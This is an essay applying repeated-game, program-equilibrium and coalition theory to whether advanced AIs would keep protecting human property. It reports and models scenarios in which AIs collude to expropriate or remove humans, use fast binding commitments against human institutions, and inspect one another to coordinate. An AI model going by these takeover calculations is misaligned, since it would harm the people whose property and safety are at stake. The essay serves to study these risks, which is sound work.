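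In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a counterexample to one step in Farrell and Maskin's main proof and replaced their conditions with slightly more demanding ones. The bridge example doesn't depend on that step, because each of its conditions can be checked directly.

Some plans also meet the definition even though both players could do better. Two firms that plan to push in every day, whatever happens, meet it because their plan contains nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore also require that no other weakly renegotiation-proof plan would make both players better off at any stage. Daily jams fail this stricter test, but some games have no plan that passes it. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a later paper, models the renegotiation itself and uses a definition under which renegotiation-proof outcomes always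 exist.

None of these definitions tests for fairness. The arrangement that gives firm A about 4 and firm B about 1.5 passes even the stricter test if both are patient enough. Firm B would like to change it, but any change that helped B would hurt A. In these models, the parties stop bargaining when any further change would hurt one of them, so letting them talk freely may not produce the just rules that people sometimes hope for.

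A legal order can limit renegotiation by giving someone a right to object to it. Farrell and Maskin describe work by De Marzo, who assumed that any player could insist at any time on going back to the original plan. Under that assumption, every outcome the folk theorem allows becomes sustainable again in a class of two-player games. Asheim suggested why players might not even try to renegotiate under such a rule. Suppose a victim agrees to forgive an offender, cheats him while he is trusting the deal, and then demands a return to the original rules. Those rules have no penalty for the victim's cheating, since both players had abandoned them when it happened. An offender who foresees this won't trust the offer of forgiveness. Courts similarly limit renegotiation when they refuse to recognise a private deal that breaks the law, although this again depends on someone being willing to enforce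 the decision.

The bridge has only two users, and Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definitions suited larger groups, where some members could make a new deal without the rest. If two large firms could settle their own disputes and keep a third off the bridge, the third firm's willingness to forgive or punish would make no difference to them. Ali and Liu (2026) study when repeated dealings deter groups, as well as individuals, from breaking an agreement.

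### Experiments with people who can talk after a breach

The theory predicts that people who can talk after a breach will punish less and so cooperate less in the first place. Laboratory experiments support the prediction about punishment better than the one about cooperation.

In *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, Andersson and Wengström (2012) had people play a two-stage game. Some could send messages only before the game, while others could also communicate between the stages. Messages sent before the game raised cooperation when players could not talk again, but had significantly less effect when they could. Their 2011 working paper had reported a significant effect only when later talk was impossible. Their explanation is that people trust early messages less if the sender will be able to revise them.

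Cooper and Kühn (2014) got a different result in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*. They recruited 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University to play 20 rounds of a pricing game, with a new partner in each round. Every round had two periods. In the first, the players got 60 points each if both chose a high price, but if one undercut the other with a medium price, the undercutter got 114 and the other got −24. In the second, they got 120 each if both chose high, 90 each if both chose medium and 30 each if both chose low. In each of these three second-period outcomes, neither player could gain by changing price alone.

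A player could therefore threaten to choose the low price in the second period if the other cheated in the first. Two players who cooperated throughout got 180 points each. A player who cheated got 144 if the other carried out the threat and 234 if the other forgave the cheating. The victim also lost up to 90 points by punishing, so players who could talk between the periods should have agreed to forget any cheating. Expecting this, they should have cheated from the start.

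Nobody could communicate during the first ten rounds, and by the tenth only 4 per cent of players chose the high price in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then let 64 of the students chat before each round, and let 76 others chat both before each round and between its two periods. The other groups either could not communicate or chose messages from a fixed menu. Players with the menu cooperated at first but soon stopped, even when the menu let them specify a punishment. Most of the punishments they chose were too mild to make cheating unprofitable.

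Among students who could chat only at the beginning, cooperation declined until the seventeenth round and then recovered. By the last round, 72 per cent of them chose the high price. Students who could also chat between the periods cooperated more from the start, and their cooperation did not decline.

Players punished less when they could renegotiate, as the theory predicts. Among players whose partner had cheated on an agreement, 45 per cent still chose the high price in the second period when they could not renegotiate, compared with 65 per cent when they could. In the last five rounds the figures were 39 and 75 per cent. Explicit threats appeared in about 14 per cent of opening conversations when players had no chance to renegotiate, but in under 2 per cent when they knew they could talk later.

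This leniency made cheating profitable. By rounds 15 and 16, players in the renegotiation group earned 35 points more on average by breaking an agreement than by keeping it, but most kept theirs. Cooper and Kühn attribute this to victims being able to scold cheaters. Victims did so in 57 per cent of the conversations that followed cheating, and 48 per cent included an apology. In terms of the theory, a scolding works like penance. It is unpleasant for the offender and leaves the victim almost no worse off, so the victim has no reason to withhold it, even while agreeing to carry on as before.

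In both experiments, a chance to talk later made earlier threats less convincing. The experiments differ on whether it reduced cooperation, but they measured slightly different things. Andersson and Wengström's result is about how much difference the early messages made, and those messages could matter less even in a group that cooperated more overall. Later experiments have also found more cooperation with communication than without it, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of talking after a breach.

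Applying Cooper and Kühn's result to AI agents would be risky. The scolding worked on students who would never knowingly meet the same partner again, presumably because they disliked being called cheats. An agent that cared only about points would have taken the extra 35. Training may give AI agents something like a dislike of reproach, but anyone relying on it would need evidence that it holds when the stakes are high.

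### Agents that can read each other

Computer programs can, in principle, examine each other before they act, while people have to guess whether someone will keep a promise. Moshe Tennenholtz's "Program Equilibrium" (2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code.

Suppose the two firms meet at the bridge only once, and each sends a lorry controlled by a program that waits if the other lorry's program is identical and otherwise pushes in. If both firms use this program, both lorries wait and each firm gets 3. If one firm uses any other program, the other firm's lorry pushes in, and the firm that deviated gets at most 1. Neither firm gains by changing its program, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the firms will never meet again. The firms need no patience, and there is nothing to renegotiate, because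 each lorry responds to a planned breach at the moment it happens. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games when they are played only once.

The instruction is fragile, since one extra space in the code would make two otherwise identical programs push in. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier one in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). His program cooperates outright with some small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would treat it and copies the result. Two such programs always cooperate, even if different people wrote them, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. Against his program, one that always pushed in would get 5 only one time in twenty and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.2. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer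 extended the method to more than two players. They found that such programs can achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem only if they share a source of random numbers.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies a similar idea to advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of AI. They suggest that AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds to check for honesty. If that proves hard, AIs might redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. They might also jointly supervise the building of a third AI to represent their shared interests, or build one successor that combines all their goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans couldn't make such deals because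 they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

Assadi doubts that AIs could rely on these methods. He argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, more like brains than like software with provable behaviour. An AI that shows another its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may therefore reveal little about what it will do. He finds a jointly built enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot, more intriguing. But one of the builders could hide a weakness in it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it properly. He also points out that rational parties can fail to agree because each has private information, for example about its own strength, that it can't prove without giving away an advantage.

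Assadi's objections count more against the claim that AIs will coordinate perfectly than against the claim that they will coordinate well enough to change the rules. How well they must coordinate depends on how much a firm could gain from a breach. Suppose the firms meet once and can inspect each other's plans first. An inspection catches a planned breach with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, and a firm that discovers a breach pushes in too. Planning a breach is then worth 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which is no more than 3 if *d* is at least ½, so an inspection that missed half of all planned breaches would be good enough. If a successful breach were worth 101 instead of 5, the inspection would have to catch 98 per cent of them.

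Moderately good inspection might therefore support much ordinary trade between AIs. A pact to seize and divide the world's property would need much better inspection, because a member that betrayed the others at the right moment might keep everything. This supports Assadi's caution where the stakes are highest. It is less reassuring about small changes to the rules, which AIs could agree on one at a time, risking little each time.

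Copies of one model would have an advantage, since they can easily confirm that their weights are identical. But identical weights don't satisfy Tennenholtz's condition, because a model's behavior also depends on its instructions and on what it has seen so far. Two copies working for rival owners may therefore behave quite differently. They would have to compare their instructions and histories as well, and their owners might forbid that.

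Humans and AIs would find it harder to make firm deals with each other. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard theory of war, in which two sides fight when they can't agree on who would win or can't trust each other to keep a bargain. He expects both problems to be severe between humans and AIs. Humans can't interpret AI systems well, and if AI capabilities keep growing, both sides will expect AIs to want new terms once they are stronger. AIs might accept a deal while humans could still resist them, but humans would know that it couldn't last.

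### Promising never to forgive

Firmer promises would also change the theory of renegotiation. An agent that can bind itself to keep an agreement can presumably bind itself not to renegotiate. Its grim threat would then be credible, because the other party would know that they could not negotiate an end to the breakdown. Arrangements that renegotiation had ruled out would become possible again. In the market with two producers, a firm could accept less than a ninth of the profit because it would believe its rival's threat to flood the market at a loss.

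Such promises are dangerous if anyone makes mistakes. Suppose that each day there is a 1 per cent chance that a faulty sensor makes one of the lorries push in. Firms bound to the grim strategy would keep order for about 100 days on average, and then lose 4 a day between them for ever. Under the one-day penance, they would lose a total of 1 from the same fault, because a day of penance brings in 5 between them instead of 6. Careful agents would probably bind themselves to something closer to penance, or leave themselves a way to undo the promise. That option would also give the other side something to bargain over.

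It may also matter who makes a binding promise first. Firm A could commit to pushing in on odd days, waiting on even days, and pushing in forever if B ever failed to wait. B would do better to accept these terms and get about 1.5 a day than to resist and get 1. If B had already made the same demand of A, and neither could withdraw, they would jam the bridge permanently. An AI agent able to make credible promises quickly could use this against humans, whose institutions take months or years to commit to anything.

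Humans could benefit from the same ability if AI agents bound themselves to enforce human claims. A buyer whose business is worth too little to the seller can't demand damages on his own, but an enforcer that had irrevocably promised to collect them could do it for him, even if the seller offered the enforcer a share of the money not to. The buyer would need some way to check that the promise was real. The agents would also have to make it while humans still had something to offer in return, or have been trained to want to make it.

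## Whether AIs could exclude humans and still trust one another

Humans can bargain for protection as long as AI agents want something from them. Once machines do all the useful work, humans may still own a great deal but have little to offer in return for its protection, and the AIs could get richer by dividing it among themselves. Some writers think the AIs would still leave human property alone, because AIs that had robbed humans would find it hard to trust one another. Critics think AIs could keep strict property law among themselves and deny humans its protection.

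### Humans as retirees

Hanson wrote his 2009 post on Overcoming Bias after asking his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want. Most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones with no values of their own. Hanson thought this was like choosing to emigrate to a country because its people were short and sickly. A sensible emigrant looks for capable people to work with, cheap goods and safety from theft and violence. A retiree cares less whether the locals want his skills, but he still needs to know they won't rob him.

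While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, Hanson wants them to be productive, law-abiding partners. Later, humans will be retirees, living on what they own. His hope for this later period depends on robots using the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with humans. Robots could not then easily drop the law that protects humans without weakening their own protection. The post doesn't explain why robots would keep one law for everyone instead of having a separate one for themselves.

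One argument for relying on law is that outsiders can check compliance more easily than values. An inspector can find out whether a company gives its workers the breaks they are owed, but would struggle to find out whether it has good values. A reader of Hanson's post objected that engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law could presumably give them other values too.

Hanson said more about the robots' motives in *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book about an economy run by "ems", software copies of human brains. In a passage that Econlib (2016) quotes, he points out that people today don't kill retirees and take their savings, because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems that everyone relies on and because many people have personal ties to retirees. Ems don't expect to become human, but they do expect to retire. Hanson told MIT IDE, a digital economy research group,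 that ems would typically run 1,000 times faster than humans and have useful careers of perhaps a century by their own reckoning. That century would last about five weeks on a human calendar, so an em that helped to rob retired humans could be retired itself within weeks.

The economist Bryan Caplan used the ems' speed to argue against Hanson. If each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, Caplan puts the yearly chance at around 40 per cent, because ems live through millennia in one human year. His figure corresponds to about 100 generations (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" was not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, which might last only a year or two. Caplan answered on Econlib that his argument made it likely that humans would be wiped out within the first year, and asked what was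 wrong with it.

One weakness of Caplan's calculation is that it treats the risk from each generation as independent. If fifty generations of ems have left humans alone, the fifty-first probably has the same reasons to do so. The 0.5 per cent might also mainly reflect doubt about what ems in general are like, in which case a hundred generations would add much less risk than he calculates. But his point about speed still matters, because a legal order among fast machines has to survive far more decisions per year than a human one.

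### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't expropriate Alaska, whose total wealth, leaving out federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to withdraw all rights from Alaskans, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Sympathy for Alaskans is part of the explanation, but he thinks the biggest reason is that every other owner would then wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they have stop working and investing, as many Russians did after the Bolshevik confiscations, so even owners who kept their property would find less to buy.

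Assadi expects AIs to reason the same way about humans. Salib and Goldstein's (2026) argument relies on AIs having something to gain from trade with people, whereas Assadi's is meant to work even if humans only collect rent and dividends.

The argument doesn't require AIs to have human instincts either. In many hunter-gatherer groups, a skilled hunter had to share his kill, and the others might ridicule, shun or eventually murder him if he refused. Assadi concludes that strong property rights come from the needs of large societies, not from human nature. An AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible could work, invest and buy paperclips with the proceeds. It would compare the number it could get this way with the number it could expect from a risky revolution. It would have reason to choose peace only if it had something to lose, which is why Assadi wants AIs to own property.

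The argument fails if AIs can easily switch to a rule that protects them but not humans. Assadi considers three such rules and thinks each is less likely to take hold than it appears.

Under the first, only one dominant AI has secure property, because nobody can resist it. This could happen if AI systems improved their own software so fast that one left everyone else far behind. In Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's model, the outcome depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is more than one and fizzles out if it is less. Assadi thinks the historical record makes a number above one about as likely as not. But past researchers had a growing supply of chips and of data from people, whereas during a very rapid software explosion the supply of chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to produce their own data.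 In January 2026 he put the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent.

Under the second rule, only agents with superhuman skill at coordinating have property. Assadi compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon has legal structures and software that the seller may never understand, but it doesn't take his stock. The comparison leaves out the state, which would punish Amazon for robbing him. If the most capable AIs also ran the courts and the police, the seller's position would be much weaker.

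The third rule protects AIs just because they are AIs. Assadi replies that people can divide the world in many natural ways and that most of these divisions never lead to war. If there were many kinds of AI, he would expect mixed coalitions of humans and AIs, or rival coalitions of AIs, to be at least as likely as a war between all AIs and all humans. He makes an exception for AIs without any rights, because they would have an obvious common cause against their owners, as slaves did.

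Critics in online debates answer that people have often written property rules to favour one group. They think this works when the group has enough force and a clear marker separates it from its victims, so that its members can cooperate without turning on each other. White Americans had dependable property law among themselves for generations while enslaving black people. Defenders of Assadi's position respond that lawyers and accountants could in principle conspire to take everything their clients own, but settle for high fees because that is easier and safer. The critics reply that clients would be in more danger if lawyers greatly outnumbered them, thought faster and controlled the army.

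The critics' point about markers also exposes a weakness in the Alaskan example. If Alaskans lost their property, Texans would have good reason to worry, because nothing about Alaskans explains why they should lose it and Texans shouldn't. AIs that expropriated humans could point to a trait that no AI would ever have, so other AIs would have less reason to worry.

### Hens, pigs and a city run by mice

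In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two AIs could agree on what belongs to each of them without accepting that most of the Earth belongs to humans. They compare this to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his own barn. He doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and his neighbours still trust him with their property. Humans never respected the property of dodos, and the laws that protect some animals today reflect human tastes.

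Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running across a board with the options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the mice to end up with little or no real power, though they don't claim to know when or how the arrangement would end. They compare this to predicting that a ball on a slope will end up at the bottom without knowing its path.

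Unlike humans, hens have never owned property, signed a contract or sued anyone. The mice are a better comparison because the law recognises them as owners from the start, but they also govern the city, and they can't notice a theft or hire a lawyer. Mice that owned a few houses and had honest trustees might last longer than mice that ruled. Human law already protects babies who inherit houses without understanding what a house is. AIs may have less reason to protect humans in this way, because every adult was once a baby but most AIs will never have been human.

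Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, asked whether AIs might see humans as humans see ants. Assadi answered with an argument from the writer Katja Grace that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. If ants could understand an offer, people would pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Filan replied that future AIs might use forms of organisation as far beyond human understanding as a company is beyond an ant's. Assadi returned to the example of the ice-cream seller. He thinks that as long as both sides began in the same property system, the less capable side keeps the rights it can understand.

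Filan then pointed out that pigs do understand, in some sense, that they don't want to die. If people were afraid of setting a bad example, they might spare pigs so that AIs would later spare people. Assadi replied that people don't do this because pigs don't observe any rule against killing, and because most people have never considered that AIs might one day have power over them, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming.

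Filan noted that people who work on AI risk have considered it, and that most of them still seem to eat meat. This is weak evidence against Assadi's argument, because one person's diet has almost no effect on how AIs will behave. But an AI in a coalition of millions could reason the same way. If the others will rob humans anyway, its refusal would hardly change the precedent, and it would lose its share. Fear of the precedent can stop the group only if its members decide together or punish those who act alone.

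### Useful and useless AIs

Filan's main objection on AXRP was that property rights exist to help productive agents work together. If humans produce nothing, AIs could take property only from those who do no useful work, so an AI with a job would have no reason to feel threatened.

Assadi answers by imagining a ladder with humans at the bottom and A, B and C AIs above them, each more capable than the last. The A AIs do useful work today, but one day B and C AIs will do all of it better. The A AIs will then be in the same position as humans, with savings and no job. If they expect this, it would be foolish for them to help establish that owners lose their property when they stop being useful.

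Filan agreed that this was plausible as long as AI kept improving, but thought AIs might be easier to upgrade than humans, so an A AI could perhaps turn itself into a B AI and never become obsolete. Assadi wondered why humans couldn't have upgrades too. Filan also thought that progress might eventually reach a limit, leaving some AIs that no successor would replace. Assadi suggested that even those could lose their jobs if tastes changed, as the makers of a children's fad do when the next one arrives.

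They then considered a world in which the best possible AIs do 60 per cent of the work and simpler AIs do the other 40 per cent. The best AIs would not fear becoming obsolete, but they might worry that robbing humans would alarm the simpler AIs into calling a general strike or demanding higher wages. Filan replied that the best AIs could take over the simpler ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi thought the simpler AIs could deter this by threatening to destroy the computers first. The simpler AIs might also be the cheapest way to do repetitive work, in which case the best AIs would just have to build more of them.

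Whether those threats would work depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how easily AIs could guard their computers against sabotage. The ladder argument seems more convincing for AIs in the middle than for those at the top. An AI that expects to be obsolete in a few years has a strong interest in the rights of the obsolete, but the AIs best able to rob humans may have the least reason to fear becoming obsolete.

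Filan's last worry was that once one AI breaks the rule and expropriates someone, the others have less reason to hold back. If each of 200 AIs independently had only a 0.5 per cent chance of starting, the chance that at least one would start is about 63 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning. He hoped that AIs would police each other, because a single unpunished theft could endanger all of them.

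Asked for numbers, he guessed that the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar was 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He attributed much of the remaining risk to one AI, or a tightly coordinated society of AIs, rapidly overtaking the rest of the world economy. He did not derive these estimates from a model. They also leave out smaller losses, such as some people losing their property in the wars and revolutions he expects to continue.

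### How large the precedent risk must be

An invented example shows how much fear it would take to deter an AI. Suppose an AI earns a return *r* on its wealth *W* every year and spends it. It discounts future income at the same rate, so *W* is also what its future income is worth to it today. Joining a seizure of human property would add a fraction *h* to its wealth. But the seizure would also set a precedent, and from then on the AI would have an added chance *q* each year, after collecting its return, of losing everything. This is the precedent risk. The AI's larger fortune would then be worth

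(1 + *h*)*W* × *r*/(*r* + *q*).

This is more than *W* when *q* < *hr*, so a risk-neutral AI, which cares only about the average result, would join the seizure in that case. If *r* is 5 per cent, the precedent risk needed to cancel the gain is 0.1 per cent a year when *h* is 2 per cent and 5 per cent a year when *h* is 100 per cent.

The value of *h* depends on how much humans still own. If humans own a share *s* of all wealth, and the AIs divide that share in proportion to what they already have, then *h* = *s*/(1 − *s*).

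| Human share of all wealth | Gain to each AI (*h*) | Yearly precedent risk that cancels the gain (*r* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900% | 45% |
| 50% | 100% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 0.56% |
| 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.005% |

Some of the disagreement comes from assuming different rows of this table. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AIs that are supposed to pretend humans control almost everything on Earth. Those AIs would leave humans alone only if they expected a very high precedent risk. Assadi expects AIs to earn most of the income and eventually own most of the property, and then a small risk would be enough to deter them. Humans would therefore be safer from this motive if their share of wealth had already shrunk by the time AIs were able to take it.

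Even without the risk of setting a precedent, general disruption could make the theft unprofitable. If humans own 2 per cent of wealth and the seizure permanently lowers every AI's income by 2 per cent, the AIs gain nothing. The effect on investment that Assadi describes could easily be this large if AIs saw the seizure as a threat to owners in general.

The figures change if a few AIs can keep all the proceeds. Suppose humans own 2 per cent of all wealth and a gang of AIs owns about 1 per cent. The gang would roughly triple its wealth by taking everything humans have, and the precedent risk would have to be about 10 per cent a year to deter it. The richer AIs would have to stop the gang, and they might well want to, since they would bear part of the precedent risk without getting any of the money.

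Other assumptions matter as well:

- An AI that dislikes risk needs less deterrence. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its income, doubling its wealth is worth only a 2.1 per cent yearly risk instead of 5 per cent.
- A more patient AI also needs less. If it discounts the future at 1 per cent a year while still earning 5 per cent, the risk that cancels a 2 per cent gain falls from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent.
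- In a very fast-growing economy, an AI that earns 50 per cent a year and discounts at the same rate would accept a risk of up to 1 per cent for the same gain.
- If the AI expected to lose only half its wealth each time instead of all of it, it would accept twice the risk.

### What determines the precedent risk

Only the danger added by robbing humans counts towards *q*. If B AIs would rob A AIs as soon as they could, whatever the A AIs had done to humans, then robbing humans puts the A AIs in no extra danger. Filan's example of the pigs suggests that this is possible, since people don't expect their kindness to animals to give them much protection from anyone stronger.

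The danger also depends on what lesson the other AIs draw. If they conclude that owners who do no work can lose their property, every AI that expects to become obsolete has something to fear, but very few do if the lesson is only that humans can lose theirs. The narrower rule might be easier to trust if AIs could inspect each other's intentions.

Financial ties may make it hard to separate human property from AI property. Suppose an AI has lent money to a company whose shares belong mostly to humans, and the company leases its computers from another AI. Taking the human shares could ruin the company's credit and leave both AIs with losses, so both would want to know exactly what was going to be taken. Hanson's hope in *The Age of Em* relies on such ties between humans and machines. If AIs could separate their finances from those of humans first, the ties would offer no protection.

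Faster turnover among AIs gives each one more reason to keep the rule, but it also means the rule has to hold more often. If a new generation arrives every month and each brings a 0.1 per cent chance that someone will apply the precedent to the previous one, the yearly risk is about 1.2 per cent, twelve times the risk needed to protect humans who own 2 per cent of wealth. But as Caplan pointed out, each new generation also has its own opportunity to rob humans.

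The risk of robbing humans can depend partly on what AIs expect. If most AIs expect any AI that robs humans to become a target, they will avoid lending to robbers and may seize their assets before others do. Robbing humans will then be dangerous, and few will try it. If most AIs expect robbers to remain respectable, they will keep trading with them, and *q* will be close to zero. Both patterns could be stable, just as driving on the left and driving on the right are. Humans benefit because the existing rule protects them, but we can't infer from that alone how many AIs would have to expect a change before robbing humans became safe.

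### When a coalition can turn on its own members

If obeying the law is a Nash equilibrium, no AI would gain by breaking it alone, but a thousand AIs might still gain by changing it together. Game theorists have several tests for whether groups would break an agreement, and these help show when excluding humans would leave the AIs less secure.

One test of a division of wealth is whether it is in the core, meaning that no group could leave the agreement and make all its members better off with what it can get by itself. Suppose three players divide 120 by majority vote, so any two can take the whole sum. If they agree on 40 each, two of them can switch to 60 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of the pair 70 and keep 50. Every division can be overturned this way, so the core is empty. To prevent this, each pair would need at least 120 between them. Adding up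 the three pairs counts each player twice, so the players would need at least 180 in total, and they have only 120.

AIs would, however, gain by excluding humans who produced nothing and couldn't defend themselves. If a group of AIs can have 120 with or without humans, giving humans 1 would leave the AIs with only 119. More generally, a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing in any division in the core. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect describe humans as such a player.

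However, a court or army that would stop the AIs from taking human property reduces what the AIs can get by themselves. If humans own 2 of the 120 and a court or army would defend that share, AIs that leave humans out have only 118, and humans can keep 2. Distrust among the AIs has a similar effect. If excluding humans would make the AIs distrust one another and lose 5 as a result, they would have 115 without humans, and humans could keep up to 5. In effect, Assadi argues that humans contribute trust to the AI economy even when they contribute no work. Calculating the core can show what follows from that claim, but not whether it is true.

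While people still run power stations, command soldiers or supply votes, they may resemble one of the three players in the majority game, and an AI could need them as allies against another AI. Once they lose that influence, they are closer to the player who adds nothing, whose removal doesn't make the others' bargain any less stable. Three AIs dividing the world by majority would have no stable division whether or not they excluded these powerless humans. If the AIs already had a stable arrangement that didn't depend on human help, they could keep it.

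Excluding humans therefore makes the AIs less secure only if humans were protecting one of them, or if the AIs relied on a rule that nobody may be excluded. In the majority game, such a rule is valuable because it stops the players from endlessly replacing each other. A rule that no AI may be excluded would also do this if the AIs could trust that it would not change.

Coalition-proof equilibrium is a less strict test of an agreement than one that counts every possible group deal. It ignores a group's plan to break the agreement if some members could then gain from a lasting betrayal of the rest. AIs that agreed to rob humans would have to consider whether they would rob each other next. If they would, the first plan may fail before it starts. The test doesn't make agreements in the three-voter game stable, though, because two players who agree on a better split for both have no reason to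 betray each other unless the third makes an offer.

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin study coalitions whose members differ in power. A ruling group must be strong enough to defeat its rivals, and no smaller group within it should be able to take over and stay in control. They find that under majority rule, three people can form a stable ruling group, but two generally can't because the stronger one can remove the weaker.

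As an invented example, suppose two AIs have powers of 8 and 10, humans have 3, and any group with more than half of the total power can remove the others for good. Together, the two AIs could remove humans, but the stronger AI would then remove the weaker one, so the weaker one refuses. Humans refuse to join either AI against the other for the same reason, so all three stay. If humans had a power of only 1, the stronger AI would have more than half of the total and could remove the other two without help.

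Suppose there is also a third AI, with a power of 6. If humans have a power of 1, the three AIs can remove them and remain stable. None of the three has more than half of their combined power of 24, and if any two removed the third, the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker. These AIs lose nothing by removing humans. If humans have a power of 3, the AIs with 6 and 8 could instead join humans and remove the AI with 10. That group is also stable, and if its members share wealth in proportion to power, each of them does better than in any other stable ruling group. Humans survive, although they have less power than any of the AIs.

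| Powers of the AIs | Power of humans | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 10 | 3 | Nobody removes anyone |
| 8 and 10 | 1 | The stronger AI removes everyone else |
| 6, 8 and 10 | 3 | Humans and the two weaker AIs remove the strongest |
| 6, 8 and 10 | 1 | The AIs remove humans and stay together |

The last row shows the outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, which requires neither affection nor perfect coordination among the AIs. The AIs restrain each other because each would be in danger if the group shrank further. Assadi could object that new AIs will keep arriving and changing the balance of power, so a group that is stable today may not be stable next year. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that the ruling group includes everyone under some conditions and leaves out the most powerful under others, so strength alone doesn't guarantee an AI a place.

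Someone outside a coalition can sometimes break it up by making one member a better offer. In an example from *The strategy of conflict and cooperation* (2018), two players join forces and get 5 each, leaving the third with 3. The third then pairs with the first, which gives the first player 6 and the third 5, while the second drops to 3. In another version of the game, a credible threat from the second player stops the third from breaking up the original pair. A human group outside an AI coalition could try the same thing, but only if it had something worth offering or a threat that the AIs believed.

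These examples assume that the players can see where each deal will lead. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) studies whether binding agreements that build up over time end in a grand coalition, one that includes everybody. For one set of payoffs, it reports finding only equilibria in which coalitions keep cycling, and it leaves open whether any other equilibrium reaches the grand coalition. The payoffs alone may therefore not determine the answer. The calculations stop at four players because the number of possible situations grows so quickly, from 52 with four players to 41,106 with six, and nobody could run them for an economy of millions of AIs.

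Humans and AIs would probably start inside a common legal order, so they would need to maintain a coalition, which may be easier than forming one. But the model also assumes that the members of each coalition settle how to divide its income when they sign, and never revisit the division. Real members could revisit it, so AIs that found it too dangerous to expel humans might keep them in the coalition and vote them a smaller share.

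## How one convention replaces another, and what AI agents do in experiments

AIs that wanted to take all or part of humans' property would have to get enough other AIs to expect that the new rule would be followed. An AI that switched alone would not benefit, just as a Swedish driver would not have benefited from driving on the right until about half of the others did. Economists have studied how a population can pass such a threshold without a government announcing a date for the switch, and researchers have since tested this with groups of people and AI agents.

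### Waiting for enough mistakes

In an essay on the economic theory of conventions, Bokrantz uses a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch hares alone. Each gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the one hunting hares gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares.

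Suppose a share *p* of the other hunters goes for the stag. A hunter who also goes for the stag gets 4*p* on average, while one who goes for hares gets 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The stag is the better choice only if *p* is more than two thirds. A population of hare hunters will therefore keep hunting hares until more than two thirds have switched to the stag, but a population of stag hunters will abandon the stag once more than a third have switched to hares.

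*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models where such a population will end up if nobody plans the outcome. Each player chooses the best reply to an incomplete record of past play, but occasionally makes a mistake. A single mistake usually changes nothing, but very rarely so many players make the same mistake at once that the other choice becomes the best reply, and the whole population switches to it. If mistakes are rare enough, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium. Kandori, Mailath and Rob published a similar model in the same year, in which successful strategies spread and random mutations take the place of mistakes. In a game like the stag hunt, both models predict the equilibrium that takes more mistakes or mutations to leave, even if everyone would be better off at the other.

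Imagine ten hunters who each choose the best reply to what the group did last time, with a 1 per cent chance of doing the opposite by mistake. If they all hunt stag, four mistakes in one round will make them switch to hares, which happens about once in 500,000 rounds. If they all hunt hares, switching back takes seven mistakes in one round, which happens about once in 855 billion rounds. They will therefore spend nearly all their time hunting hares, although they would eat twice as well if they all hunted stag.

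A wait of 855 billion rounds is too long to matter in practice, so the theory is a poor guide to when a convention will change. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) mentions Glenn Ellison's observation that a switch by random error can take extremely long, and his later finding that it can happen much sooner if the population can move through a series of nearby states. It also mentions Bergin and Lipman's proof that a modeller can make any stable convention win by choosing suitable error rates.

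If the ten hunters were copies of one AI model that always made the same mistake at the same time, all of them would switch about once in 100 rounds, and neither convention would last long. Real copies would see different things and so share fewer mistakes, but their conventions could still be less stable than those of people.

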